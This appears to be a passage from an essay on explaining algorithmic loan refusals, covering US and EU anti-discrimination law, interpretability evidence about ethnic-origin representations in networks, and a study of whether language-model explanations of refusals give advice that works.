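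If the refused applicant lives in the United States, that leaves her with a claim of intentional discrimination. The analyst's experiment would show that the network's representation of her ethnic origin raised her estimate, but not that anyone at the lender wanted this. She could argue that an inferred ethnic origin is not a neutral criterion, so a refusal that depends on it is discrimination based on ethnic origin. A court would have to decide whether the new wording allows this argument. Her case would be much stronger if a manager had read the analyst's report and kept the network because of what it did. If the manager had merely filed the report, the lender would say that knowing about an effect is different from intending it, though a cautious lender may decide that it is safer not to have the network analysed at all.

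The evidence could also help her show that the lender's stated reason was false. In employment cases, American courts allow a jury to infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation, and a similar argument may work in credit cases. But a lender that gave the wrong reason because it misunderstood its own network has a more innocent excuse than one that lied.

Disparate impact claims are still available for some loans. The Supreme Court has accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation. Several states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, also have strong laws against credit discrimination. Private plaintiffs and states will have to bring most of these cases, because federal agencies have withdrawn. Berry (2026),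 in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission was one of the latest to withdraw.

In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff can use statistics on refusals to show the effect. Component evidence matters later, when the parties argue over whether the lender could have met its needs with less harm. A plaintiff's expert could set the ethnic origin direction to its midpoint and test the edited network on past loans. If the edited network predicts default about as well and the gap in refusals shrinks, the plaintiff has a working alternative to show the court. The results for the two hiring models that lost less than half a point suggest this is realistic, at least for language models.

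Lenders may object that finding the direction requires them to sort borrowers by race. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's complaint that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices. The edit itself gives everyone the same value, so it seems less open to this objection than a separate limit for each group.

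### What a claimant could prove in the European Union

EU law does not require the applicant to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers services offered to the public. It prohibits direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot objectively justify it.

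In *CHEZ* (2015), the CJEU considered a practice that could have been either direct or indirect discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, and within easy reach elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the Court held that the directive protected her too.

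If a lender's network penalises a postcode, evidence that it uses a representation of ethnic origin would support a claim of direct discrimination, although a court would have to accept that what the network responds to can count as the lender's reason. A lender that reads its analyst's report of this evidence and changes nothing has made its own decision to keep using the network.

A claim of indirect discrimination is easier, since the applicant can rely on refusal rates. The lender must then show that its practice is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, and it would struggle to show necessity if an edited network worked equally well. Component evidence can also help the lender. Once the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that there was none, and showing that the ethnic origin direction has no effect on any estimate would help it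 answer the direct claim. This would help less against the indirect claim, because refusal rates can differ between ethnic groups without any such direction.

### Nobody asks a loan officer for her neurons

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object to holding algorithms to a stricter standard than people. A court that wants to know why a loan officer refused an applicant asks for her reasons, meaning what she believed and what she was trying to do. It accepts those reasons without a brain scan, although human thinking is far from transparent. Zerilli and his colleagues think an algorithm's explanation should usually be of the same practical kind. Doshi-Velez and Kortz had already made this comparison, noting that signals flowing through a person's neurons would be no easier to read than bits flowing through a machine.

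This argument seems right as a case against sending the applicant a list of components, but it is a weaker case against looking inside a network at all. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that people often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions. Courts tolerate this partly because they have nothing better. As Batson noted, someone can rerun a network with one fact changed, which gives courts a better option.

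A loan officer can also be held accountable for her reasons, since a lawyer can question her and her employer can dismiss her if she lied. The hiring models gave reasons of the same practical kind, which never mentioned race, but no one stood to lose anything if those reasons were false. A hidden factor in the network also affects everyone who applies, whereas a prejudiced officer harms only the applicants she sees.

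The law also requires more explanation from some people than from others. Doshi-Velez and Kortz observe that an American judge must explain a criminal sentence, while nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. One justification for exempting juries is that public pressure might push them towards popular but wrong verdicts, but this does not apply to a network. In 2017, they recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard of explanation to people for the time being, and left open that the standards might later diverge.

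They also point out that a doctor can usually explain a diagnosis months later even if she wrote nothing down, but an AI system keeps no record of a decision unless someone designs it to. To answer a challenge next year, the lender has to store the applicant's transactions and the exact version of the network that scored them.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz suggest that it is reasonable to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, there is some value in learning that it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. The same conditions would work well for component evidence. Such evidence would not be needed for routine refusals, but it would be worth the expense if, for example, two applicants with nearly identical finances got different answers, or if the lender refused one ethnic group much more often than that group's repayment records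 could explain.

### The right reason and the wrong advice

Most people who receive a refusal also want to know how to succeed next time. Arunkumar (2026) found in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that a true reason often doesn't include this information. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States, where the rules exclude families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a suitable home. This family is excluded on both grounds. The language model Gemma-4-12B, asked to explain the refusal, wrote that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family gets its assets below $100,000 and applies again, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

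Arunkumar defines a reason as a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal. Changing the facts named in an explanation can reverse the refusal only if they include at least one fact from every reason. The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that mentions only assets leaves out the second. When reasons overlap, changing one shared fact can be enough. Suppose a lender refuses people who have high debts and either irregular wages or no savings. For someone with all three problems, the reasons are {debts, wages} and {debts, savings}, so paying off the debts removes both.

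Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, taken from benefit programmes and from software that controls access to computer systems. In six of the seven, the reasons for a refusal rarely overlapped. In at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons, addressing just one would not have reversed the decision. The models' explanations named facts whose correction could reverse the decision in 23% to 99% of these refusals, depending on the model. The five commercial models did best, at 92% or more, but their average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons.

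Arunkumar's measures of correctness were about as good as chance at separating explanations that could help from those that could not. Three language models acting as judges gave 84–89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 for correctness. But when Arunkumar asked the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, whether acting on the explanation would work, its ratings separated the two kinds almost perfectly.

Even these figures overstate how well the advice works, because they count an explanation as a success if any change to the facts it names would work. When Arunkumar told three smaller models to say exactly what the person should change, and then made those changes, the person's request succeeded only 17–21% of the time. Asking for every rule behind the refusal improved results for all the open models that had much room to improve. Giving the three smaller models the full list of reasons, computed from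 the rules, raised their average success rate to 95%.

Some applicants who are refused a benefit can do nothing to change the outcome. Arunkumar enumerated the possible cases under three sets of benefit rules. In 45–86% of the cases with several reasons for refusal, facts that the applicant cannot change, such as citizenship, were enough for a refusal. These are shares of possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants, but an agency that advised an applicant in such a case on how to qualify would be wasting their time.

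A component account has the same weakness. If two attention heads each add enough to the score for a refusal, an applicant who receives an accurate description of only one can correct the fact behind it and still be refused. The lender can't list every reason in its network as Arunkumar did, because two years of transactions can vary in too many ways. But it can test a specific piece of advice by running the altered application, as it did when it found that lower repayments would bring her estimate down to 7%.

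That figure applies only to the current network. The applicant may need a year to pay off her debts, and by then the lender may have retrained the network or lowered its limit. To make the advice dependable, the lender would have to promise to approve her if she follows it within a stated time.
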